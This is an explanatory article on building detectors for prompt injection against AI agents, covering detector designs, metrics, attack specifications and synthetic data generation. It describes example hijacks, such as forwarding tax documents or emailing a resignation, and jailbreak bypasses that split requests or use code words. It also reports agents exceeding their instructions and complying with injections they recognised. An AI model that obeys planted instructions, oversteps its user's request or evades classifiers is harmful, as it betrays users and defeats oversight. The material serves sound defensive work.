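# Building attack detectors for AI agents before real attacks exist to learn from

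## What an agent attack detector does and why it is built before attacks are common

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Much of the text these tools return comes from strangers, who can put instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attack detector is a program that monitors an agent for such attacks. It scores a piece of text, an action or a measurement taken inside the model, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

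Detectors in computer security usually learn from past attacks. A spam filter, for example, trains on large numbers of messages that people have marked as spam. People building a detector for a new agent seldom have comparable data, because few attackers have tried the agent yet, and security firms that do find attacks often publish how many they found but not the attacks themselves. The engineering problem is to build a detector without such examples and to know how far to trust it.

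### The agent loop and a planted email

Agents work in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model answers with a tool call, which contains a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, called the tool output. The software adds this output to the model's context, the text the model processes before each step, and the model then produces another tool call or a final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, describe the same loop in six steps, with optional stages for fetching documents and for reasoning. A trace is the record of a whole session, including its tool calls and outputs.

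Agents are vulnerable because their context puts the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, which are trustworthy, in the same sequence of text as tool output, which is not. Developers put separators between the parts, but nothing forces the model to follow them, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for a command.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a simple example. A user asks a browser agent to summarise their unread emails. In one of the emails, an attacker instructs the agent to drop the summary and forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. Nothing has gone wrong when the agent reads this email, since reading it is part of the task. If the agent ignores the instruction and delivers the summary, the attack has failed. If it searches for the tax documents and sends them, it is compromised, meaning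 that it is acting on the attacker's instructions. It may still deliver the summary afterwards, and the user may notice nothing.

In *AgentDrift*, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent traces, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) assume an attacker who controls only one piece of tool output and has no influence over the user's request, the model or the tools. They distinguish three ways such an attack can succeed. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues normally for a while after the injection, takes a single bad step, and then returns to normal.

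In test data, agents often read an injected instruction without obeying it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) sorts recorded runs from AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, into 2,294 compromised traces, 392 benign ones and 4,987 in which an attack was present but did not reach its goal. These proportions are weak evidence about today's agents, because a single model from May 2024 produced 81% of the compromised traces. But with so many failed attacks in the data, a builder has to decide early whether the detector should flag them.

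### Three places to look

A detector can examine the content coming in, the actions going out, or the model's internal states in between.

Checking the content means scoring tool output around the time the agent reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans files, web pages and command output before they enter a coding agent's context, and adds a warning for the agent when something resembles a hijacking attempt. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check in Google's browser, where a classifier examines every page the agent visits and blocks actions based on content it has flagged.

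Checking the text an agent reads can raise an alarm before any harm occurs, but a great deal of innocent text looks like an attack. When Google's threat intelligence teams searched the public web for known injection phrases, most of the raw matches were harmless, and many of those came from research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Builders call such cases hard negatives. Some tool output is also supposed to direct the agent, as when a user asks it to set up a project by following the instructions in a configuration file, so the presence of an instruction does not prove an attack.

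Checking the actions means comparing each proposed tool call with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a summary of their inbox, the agent has no reason to send tax documents to a stranger, whatever the emails said. Anthropic's second detector makes this comparison using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool output so that injected text cannot reach the detector, and the agent's commentary so that a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. Chrome's equivalent, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of the proposed action and can veto the action.

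That isolation limits what the detector can catch. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, Anthropic's detector cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. An action detector also misses an injection that distorts the summary without causing a suspicious tool call. Checking surface features is not enough either, because one bad step among many good ones is hard to find without following the whole session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple statistical classifier on surface features of their traces, and it caught 88.0% of full hijacks but only 23.1% of delayed ones and 8.2% of partial ones.

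The remaining option is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, along with attention weights that determine how strongly each part of the context influences the next word. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Wang and colleagues describe detectors that track attention as it shifts from the trusted prompt to the injected text, and another that uses activations to detect when the model follows an instruction it should have treated as data. In principle, this approach can catch the moment the model starts to obey the injected text instead of only reading it. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. It is also the least explored of the three options, used in only three of the 41 defence papers in the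 survey.

Anthropic's system combines these checks, so an injection has to get past the content detector and then produce an action that looks legitimate to a second detector that never saw the injected text. The usual alternative, asking a person to approve each step, gives less protection than it seems to, because Anthropic found that its users accept 93% of approval requests and stop paying close attention.

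### How to count a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 sessions, 100 of which contain an attack, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. It is also called recall or the true-positive rate. Some publications give the false-negative rate, which is the share of attacks missed, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, here 90 of 108, or about 83%. It depends on the mix of attacks and benign sessions as well as on the detector, and it falls sharply when attacks are rare.

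All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more benign sessions. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every attack is paired with every benign session, which makes 90,000 pairs in this example, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the attack has the higher score. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC can't be calculated from the table because it requires the score of each session. A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because its false-positive rate may be too high at the threshold that catches enough attacks.

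Anthropic's action detector illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions. Its fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. But on a set of real dangerous actions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route, so most false alarms lead to only one retry. If each one ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance in long tasks.

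### What real attacks look like so far

Real injections exist on the open web, but they are few and mostly crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections, most of which were variations on a few stock phrases. When the researchers tried such injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages, the models followed them at most 8% of the time. Google also searched the web for injections and found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. It found few attempts to steal data, and those looked to Google like individual experiments.

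Some of that crudeness may come from the search method. Both teams began by matching known phrases, so they could have missed carefully worded injections, and neither could search private mailboxes. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on criminal forums offer tools that generate injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. But Proofpoint says most reporting on the subject is based on researchers' work and speculation rather than on exploitation by criminals.

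People already attack AI agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a report by OWASP, a software security organisation, which lists known vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk. One entry concerns a tool server named postmark-mcp, whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data. Such reports are much less useful for building a detector that judges sessions, because they describe flaws and outcomes. The detector needs traces, and many kinds of agent compromise have left hardly any traces.

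Where researchers have collected real attacks, the samples are lopsided. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding agents. Two accounts supplied 81% of them, and 86.3% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the agent was supposed to install. Prompt injection was almost absent. The team ran 12 detection tools on these samples and on a much broader set that it had generated and verified. Scoring on the real samples alone changed one tool's detection rate by 66 percentage points and moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A small set of real attacks can therefore badly mislead someone building a detector if one attacker produced most of it.

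### The cost of waiting and the trouble with invented attacks

If builders wait for real attacks to train a detector on, their first examples will come from victims. An agent can send mail, move money and delete files with its user's permissions, and a successful attack can spread quickly. In March 2026, backdoored copies of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks rely on, were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available in a public software repository. That attack came through the software supply chain rather than a planted email, but it suggests how little time there may be to collect examples and retrain a detector.

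Real examples also accumulate slowly. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions has 52 cases, because each one required an agent to attempt something harmful in a real session and a person or a later check to catch it. In all 52, an overeager agent exceeded its instructions, with no attacker involved. Anthropic tuned its action detector to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the behaviours it had examples of, but it also relies on the detector to stop hijacked agents.

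If a detector has been developed and tested only on synthetic attacks, its good results may reflect how those attacks were made. The system that missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data. The comparison is loose, since the two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, and with only 52 real cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, the synthetic figure alone would have been too optimistic. Synthetic data also contain patterns that come from whatever produced them. A single language model wrote all of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's traces, and they measured how often it reused the same templates. They also found that a second model, used to check the labels, misclassified hard negatives. Wang and colleagues report that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use a program to search for wording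 that works, while most tests of defences still use attacks written by hand.

Builders have four substitutes for real attack data. Synthetic attacks are examples that a language model or a template generates to train or test the detector. A simulated adversary is a person or program that attacks the defended agent, observes the result and tries again. An automated attacker at OpenAI found an email this way that made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO. Older attack data come from related problems, such as the malicious software packages from which Guo and colleagues took patterns to put into their generated skills. Models of normal behaviour need no attack data, because they learn what an agent's ordinary sessions look like and flag departures from them.

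## Define the attack and collect normal traffic

Before producing any substitute for real attacks, a builder has to decide what counts as an attack. A language model that writes synthetic attacks needs a description of an attack, and a model of normal behaviour needs sessions that someone has judged normal. Researchers use three rules. Under the first, a case is an attack if injected text is present; under the second, only if the agent acts on that text; and under the third, if the agent's action departs from what the user asked for, for any reason.

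### One trace under three rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread emails, and the session runs as follows. The last three columns show which steps each rule marks as an attack.

| Step | What the agent does | Injected text present | Agent acts on it | Action departs from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the unread emails | No | No | No |
| 2 | Opens a colleague's email, which asks for the sales slides | No | No | No |
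| 3 | Opens a stranger's email, which contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Searches the user's files for tax documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Archives a newsletter | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Tries to email the documents to the stranger, but the mail server rejects the address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Gives the user the summary | Yes | No | No |

At step 3 the agent has only read the stranger's email. Only the first rule marks this step, which suits a content detector. The first rule also marks steps 5 and 7, but only because the email is still in the agent's context. At step 5 the agent tidies the inbox without being asked. The third rule marks both this and the attempted theft, so a detector trained on that rule learns to catch overeager agents as well as hijacked ones. An operator who wants to block harmful actions may welcome this, but one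 who wants to know whether somebody is attacking the system will not.

A narrower version of the first rule marks only the turn straight after the agent reads the injected text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, compared this narrow label with the broad one and with a label for whether the attack eventually succeeded, using traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained activation probes on each label and tested them on tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from training. AUROCs were 0.959 to 0.976 for the narrow label, 0.874 to 0.932 for the broad one, and 0.825 to 0.891 for eventual success. They scored each probe against its own label, so these results show which label is easiest to learn, but a builder may still need one of the harder ones.

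The second rule takes more work to apply. A trace does not record which piece of text caused an action, so someone has to judge that and also decide how far an attack must get to count. At step 6 the agent is compromised, but a test program that only checks whether the documents arrived would record a failed attack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) addresses this by separately recording whether the attacker's exact goal was met, whether the agent finished the user's task, and which tool calls changed something outside the agent.

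*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) splits the process more finely. For each of about 460,000 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant, it records whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email got past the defences and triggered a tool call, and whether the call had the right recipient and content. The defences stopped about half of the submissions, and another 47% got through without triggering a tool call. Only 0.72% succeeded completely, so a builder who kept only full successes would discard more than 99% of the attempts.

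Successful attacks are even rarer on models that resist attacks well. In Dong and colleagues' runs, attacks succeeded in 24.1% of the Qwen3-8B traces that contained an injection. For GLM-5.2, a much larger model, the rate was only 0.4%, or about 160 of 39,800 traces.

When applied to tool calls alone, the third rule misses an injection that only distorts the summary, just as an action detector would. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call this content-only manipulation in *The Devil is in the Context*.

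Even the first rule can produce wrong labels if a builder labels traces by the test's settings instead of their contents. In AgentDojo, the agent sees the injected text only if it opens the item that contains it. In 44% of Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B traces, the agent never saw the injected text, although every run had an attack set up.

Storing several facts about each step is therefore safer than storing a single label. Chang and colleagues recommend labelling what an injection is designed to do and separately reporting what the agent did, because the same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A builder can later work out any of the three labels from these records.

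### Failed and successful attacks leave different signals

The difference between attempted and successful attacks also affects how to judge a detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) tested five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal states. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each received 2,000 prompts with an injection and 1,000 benign prompts. Every prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, and a block of outside content.

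A separate language model judged every response twice, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response followed the injected instructions, not if it merely quoted them or warned about them. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey did not use these outcomes to train the detectors. They then compared the successful attacks and the failed attacks separately with the same benign prompts.

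The five detectors measure different things:

- PIShield is a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-Lens translates activations into words the model is close to producing, and a classifier looks among them for ideas such as "fake" or "injection". It also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't always raise an alarm before the model answers.
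- Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved from the trusted task to the outside content. If T is the attention on the task and U the attention on the outside content, the score is U / (T + U), averaged over selected parts of the model.
- The Role Confusion probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the outside content resembles that of a developer's instructions.
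- The exposure probe is Dong and colleagues' detector for injected text in the latest tool output.

| AUROC | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

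PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. A single score for both kinds of attack doesn't show this difference. Across all 2,000 Qwen attacks, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.793 and Attention Tracker had 0.794, so a builder who saw only those figures would think the two were equally good.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens track whether the model recognises an attack, while the others track whether the injected text is shaping its response. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and to refuse, but a model that recognises an attack does not always refuse it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model acknowledged the risk in its written reasoning but did not defend against it.

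The training label affects what a detector tracks but does not fully determine it. Dong and colleagues trained their probe on the presence of injected text, yet it ranked successful attacks higher than failed ones. BASIS, a study by Qin and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey cite, shows the label's effect more clearly. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953.

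In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, successful and failed attacks may differ in wording, length or type, and a detector could be picking up those differences. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successes were failed attacks that the researchers had strengthened with a stock recipe. But Qwen shows the same pattern, and only 53 of its 800 successes were produced that way. The study also used single responses instead of long sessions with tools. The comparison is a good reason to report results for successful and failed attacks separately, but it is weak evidence for choosing Attention Tracker for a real agent.

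### Writing the specification

All three rules work only if someone can tell an injected instruction from a legitimate one. The wording alone is not enough to tell them apart, because users sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in a file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) counts an indirect injection only when an agent follows an instruction from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe on a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but it is not an injection because following it serves the user's objective.

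*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from instructions to claims. It defines planted content as an attack when the content is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one test case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The amount in the record is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer has given no instruction, yet an agent that accepts the claim overpays. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false answer would be a lie but not an injection, because the buyer is the right source for it.

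The attack specification can include or leave out claims that misrepresent the current state of affairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a defence that finds and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but attacks that made such claims still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Leaving these claims out therefore leaves a known gap. Including them means the detector must compare claims with a trustworthy record, so it makes sense to cover only decisions for which the agent can see such a record.

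People can apply this definition, but not perfectly. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and disagreed about the authority condition in roughly one in seven, more often than about the other two conditions. The user's request in each draft was supposed to make clear which source had authority. Real requests seldom do, so labels on real traffic are likely to be noisier.

A specification should settle these questions before anyone labels or generates data. For the email agent in the trace above, it might look like this:

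| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can send emails, attachments and calendar invitations from outside the company. Cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or internal records. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows which tools the agent has and the user's name, but not today's request or the rest of the mailbox. |
| Attacker's goals | Obtain private documents, send mail in the user's name, change a figure or recipient in a task the user did request, or plant a lasting rule in the agent's memory. |
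| Authority | The user chooses recipients, the company directory supplies their addresses, and emails supply facts for summaries. |
| Permitted behaviour that resembles an attack | Sending a file to an outside address the user named, following setup steps in a document the user pointed to, and summarising an article about prompt injection. |

The authority entry should be specific to each decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to share something with a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent carry out a decision already made, whereas following the document would widen that decision to include Bob.

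Chang and colleagues offer nine questions that work well as a checklist for the attacker's part of the specification:

- Does the system trust the source?
- Is the attack split across several inputs?
- Can the user see it?
- Can a person understand it without decoding it?
- Does it wait for some condition?
- Does it change the agent's memory or settings?
- Does it concern the same topic as the user's task?
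- Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their content?
- Does it leave the user's task intact?

The questions cover cases that are easy to forget. In one demonstrated attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page got the agent to start a server for its files, and a second got it to open that server to the internet. A detector that checks each page separately could miss the attack. Chang and colleagues applied their categories to nine existing benchmarks and found that 13% of the possible pairs of properties appeared in none of the benchmarks.

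If an agent has a narrow purpose, developers can also draw training examples from the list of permitted behaviour. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector for such agents from about 30 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair inside the agent's role and one outside it. For a recipe assistant, a pair might be a question about baking a cake and one about recycling. This method has limited use for indirect injection, because the attackers in the paper type into the chat themselves and a general email agent's role has no such clear boundary.

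### Collecting benign traffic

A builder can collect benign traffic before any attack occurs, but published attack datasets often contain little of it. Hashmi and colleagues used a version of BIPIA, a benchmark of documents with injections, that had 175,000 attack examples and 1,200 benign ones. Their test set from the email contest had only 203 benign emails. A detector that wrongly flags one benign email in 200 would produce about one false alarm on that set on average, which is too few to measure the rate.

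Recorded sessions are the closest match to what the detector will see. Before launch, they can come from the company's own staff, as Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls did. Each record should include every tool call with its arguments, the full tool output, and the user's request, which is needed to apply the third rule. Recorded sessions also contain private information. If a builder replaces names with obvious placeholders only in the benign sessions, the detector may learn to treat placeholders as a sign that a session is benign. Using realistic substitute names in both benign and attack data avoids this. The recordings may also contain unnoticed attacks.

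Scripted runs cover tasks that staff seldom try. The builder sets up test accounts, gives the agent a list of tasks and lets it work with no attacker present. Zhang and colleagues ran all 90 of their final cases this way, which confirmed that the agent could complete the tasks and produced a benign counterpart for each attack. Replaying tool calls from a benchmark takes less work. Scripted environments tend to be too simple, though. A test mailbox with twelve short emails lacks the forwarded threads, automatic notices and half-relevant attachments of a real one.

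Contractors can supply some of that untidiness. Their sessions will vary more if the builder gives them goals instead of exact wording, and lets them change their minds or tell the agent to follow the instructions in a document. They can also note afterwards which actions they meant to authorise. This gives the builder labels for the third rule from the person who made the request, which recorded sessions usually lack.

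Benign examples from any source should resemble the attack examples in everything except the attack. Otherwise the detector can learn to recognize where the data came from instead of recognizing attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied agents that work from screenshots. Some of the attacks were banners placed over the screen, and the study compared them with harmless banners at the same step of the same session, with the same position, size and font. A probe that only detects banners can't distinguish the two. For an email agent, the equivalent is a harmless message of similar length in the same place in the mailbox.

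### Hard negatives

Ordinary benign traffic contains few of the harmless inputs that detectors mistake for attacks, so builders have to collect these hard negatives deliberately. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set of them called NotInject. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attack datasets than in benign ones, and used a language model and three human reviewers to trim the list. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of these trigger words.

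Existing detectors did badly on it. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged more than 99% of the sentences, and the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%. LlamaGuard3 flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in other test sets. A low false-positive rate on hard negatives is therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate.

Li and Liu traced the problem to individual words. They ran their own detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded the ones it classified as attacks. These were all errors, since no single token can be an attack. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with the new sentences included. They published a later version of the work as *PIGuard*.

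| Training data | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 generated attacks in varied formats | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| Plus the harmless sentences as well | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The middle row shows a risk of relying on synthetic attacks. The extra attacks improved detection but also made the detector more likely to flag harmless text, until the researchers added benign examples to balance them. The final result may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the same language model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences in much the same way.

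Hashmi and colleagues found a similar effect in their email work. A simple text classifier trained on attack datasets wrongly flagged 65.2% of the sentences in NotInject. Adding some NotInject sentences to the training data cut that rate to 0.6% on the remaining ones, with only a small loss of accuracy on BIPIA. Raising the threshold worked much less well. When it was high enough to bring false positives on NotInject down to about 5%, one detector caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks.

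The training and test sentences again came from the same small collection, and the gains did not carry over to every kind of attack. At its strict setting, the complete system flagged only 2% of NotInject but caught only 2.3% of the attacks in an NVIDIA dataset of injections hidden in tool output. At a looser setting, it caught all of those attacks but flagged 28% of NotInject. A general-purpose language model, given only a description of the task, caught 75% of the NVIDIA attacks and flagged 1.5% of NotInject.

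When Hashmi and colleagues sorted a sample of their false alarms, the largest groups were technical instructions (30%), discussions of security or computer platforms (26%), trigger words used in another sense (20%), and creative writing or role-play (16%). NotInject consists mostly of short, free-standing requests, so a builder also needs longer examples from the agent's own work, such as installation guides, security newsletters and colleagues' emails full of requests. The specification's list of permitted behaviour is a good place to start looking.

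## Generate synthetic attacks from a written specification

A builder with a specification and a stock of benign traffic can use a language model to write the missing attacks. The builder turns the specification into rules, and the model writes examples of what the rules forbid and what they allow. The builder then varies the examples, removes the flawed ones and trains a classifier on the rest.

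In a well-documented case, Anthropic built classifiers to stop people from using a chat model to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The attackers are the users, who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Hijacked agents are a different problem, but the pipeline doesn't depend on the subject. People also spent thousands of hours attacking the resulting classifiers.

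### From rules to a trained classifier

The pipeline starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list also covers harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which this classifier is not meant to block. Some allowed entries use vocabulary from the blocked list in an innocent setting, such as purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program. These entries provide hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble attacks, before any detector has produced false positives.

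A language model then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Anthropic used a version of its model that it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful examples.

The next step is augmentation, making altered copies of each example. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the developer's instructions around them, applied known jailbreaking techniques, and combined these changes. Each change should preserve the example's meaning so that the copy can keep the original's label. Classifiers trained with more kinds of change were generally more robust, as were larger classifiers and those with more training data.

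Some generated examples are faulty. The generator may refuse or go off topic, and a refusal labelled as harmful content trains the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Anthropic used another language model to find and remove refusals. Altering a request can also destroy its meaning. To filter out such cases from their test data, the team compared the model's answers to the original and altered requests, and dropped the altered request if the answers had too little in common.

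Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from the model that doesn't refuse, and that the supposedly benign requests aren't too close to the forbidden categories. For their prototype, they had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and adding these to the training data helped. When they built a later system, they left such data out because its "benign" requests resembled forbidden ones too closely. Their advice comes from practical experience, and they did not test all of it in controlled experiments.

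Adding examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary benign text. The classifier probably learns from these examples where the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests lies. Without them, it flags more borderline requests, so the builder has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and more attacks get through.

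The team trained one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The output classifier scores the text as the model produces it, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway. Once it has stopped an answer, a low score on later words can't undo that. The score that counts at position *t* is therefore the highest so far:

*m*ₜ = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after reading *t* tokens (words or pieces of words), that the whole answer is harmful. Training on *m*ₜ alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture, (1 − ω)*p*ₜ + ω*m*ₜ, and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. A detector that can halt an agent mid-session has the same problem, since one high score ends the session.

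### What the classifiers stopped

Anthropic's results come from two systems, and the human testing was on the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use.

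The later system had a longer allowed list, more training data and a smaller, cheaper classifier. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same chat model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The held-out attempts used techniques and alterations absent from the training data, which makes the test much stronger than one on more examples of the same kind. Still, a program assembled them from mostly known building blocks, and the team used its jailbreak data to choose the thresholds. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who studies this particular system. Although the overall false alarm rate was low, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions,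 compared with 1.5% of an easier set. An agent detector could similarly raise false alarms on a user who works in computer security.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two ways around the original design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, such as the functions in a code file, and ask the model to combine them. The attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which look innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer.

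The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The team used the same kind of classifier they already had for inputs and trained it on synthetic data as before. Some coded answers make no sense without the question, so the old output classifier could not have learned to recognise them from any number of extra examples.

The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so the team put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it. In the final version, they replaced that first classifier with an activation probe. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

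| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it.

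The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture. The exchange classifier seems more robust than the separate classifiers, but a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence that the final system is more robust than the two before it. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

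### A calendar assistant

Sharma and colleagues could write rules about topics, because a question about making a chemical weapon is dangerous whoever asks it. But whether an instruction is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, so the generator has to write a whole situation, including the user's request, the tool output and whatever shows who has authority over the decision. The detector also needs to see the user's request, much as the exchange classifier needed to see the question.

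Take an assistant that reads invitations and attached documents, and can create, move and delete events, invite guests and share the calendar. A builder might vary its attacks like this:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Event title, description, location field, guest's name, reply note, attached document | 6 |
| Goal | Reveal private appointments, add an outsider to a meeting, cancel a meeting, replace a video-call link, plant a lasting rule in memory | 5 |
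| Closeness to the user's task | Same or different field of activity, each with a related or unrelated topic | 4 |
| Wording | Direct order, polite request, fake system notice, false statement of fact | 4 |
| Language | English, Spanish, German, Arabic, Mandarin | 5 |
| Tool format | JSON, iCalendar, plain text, HTML | 4 |

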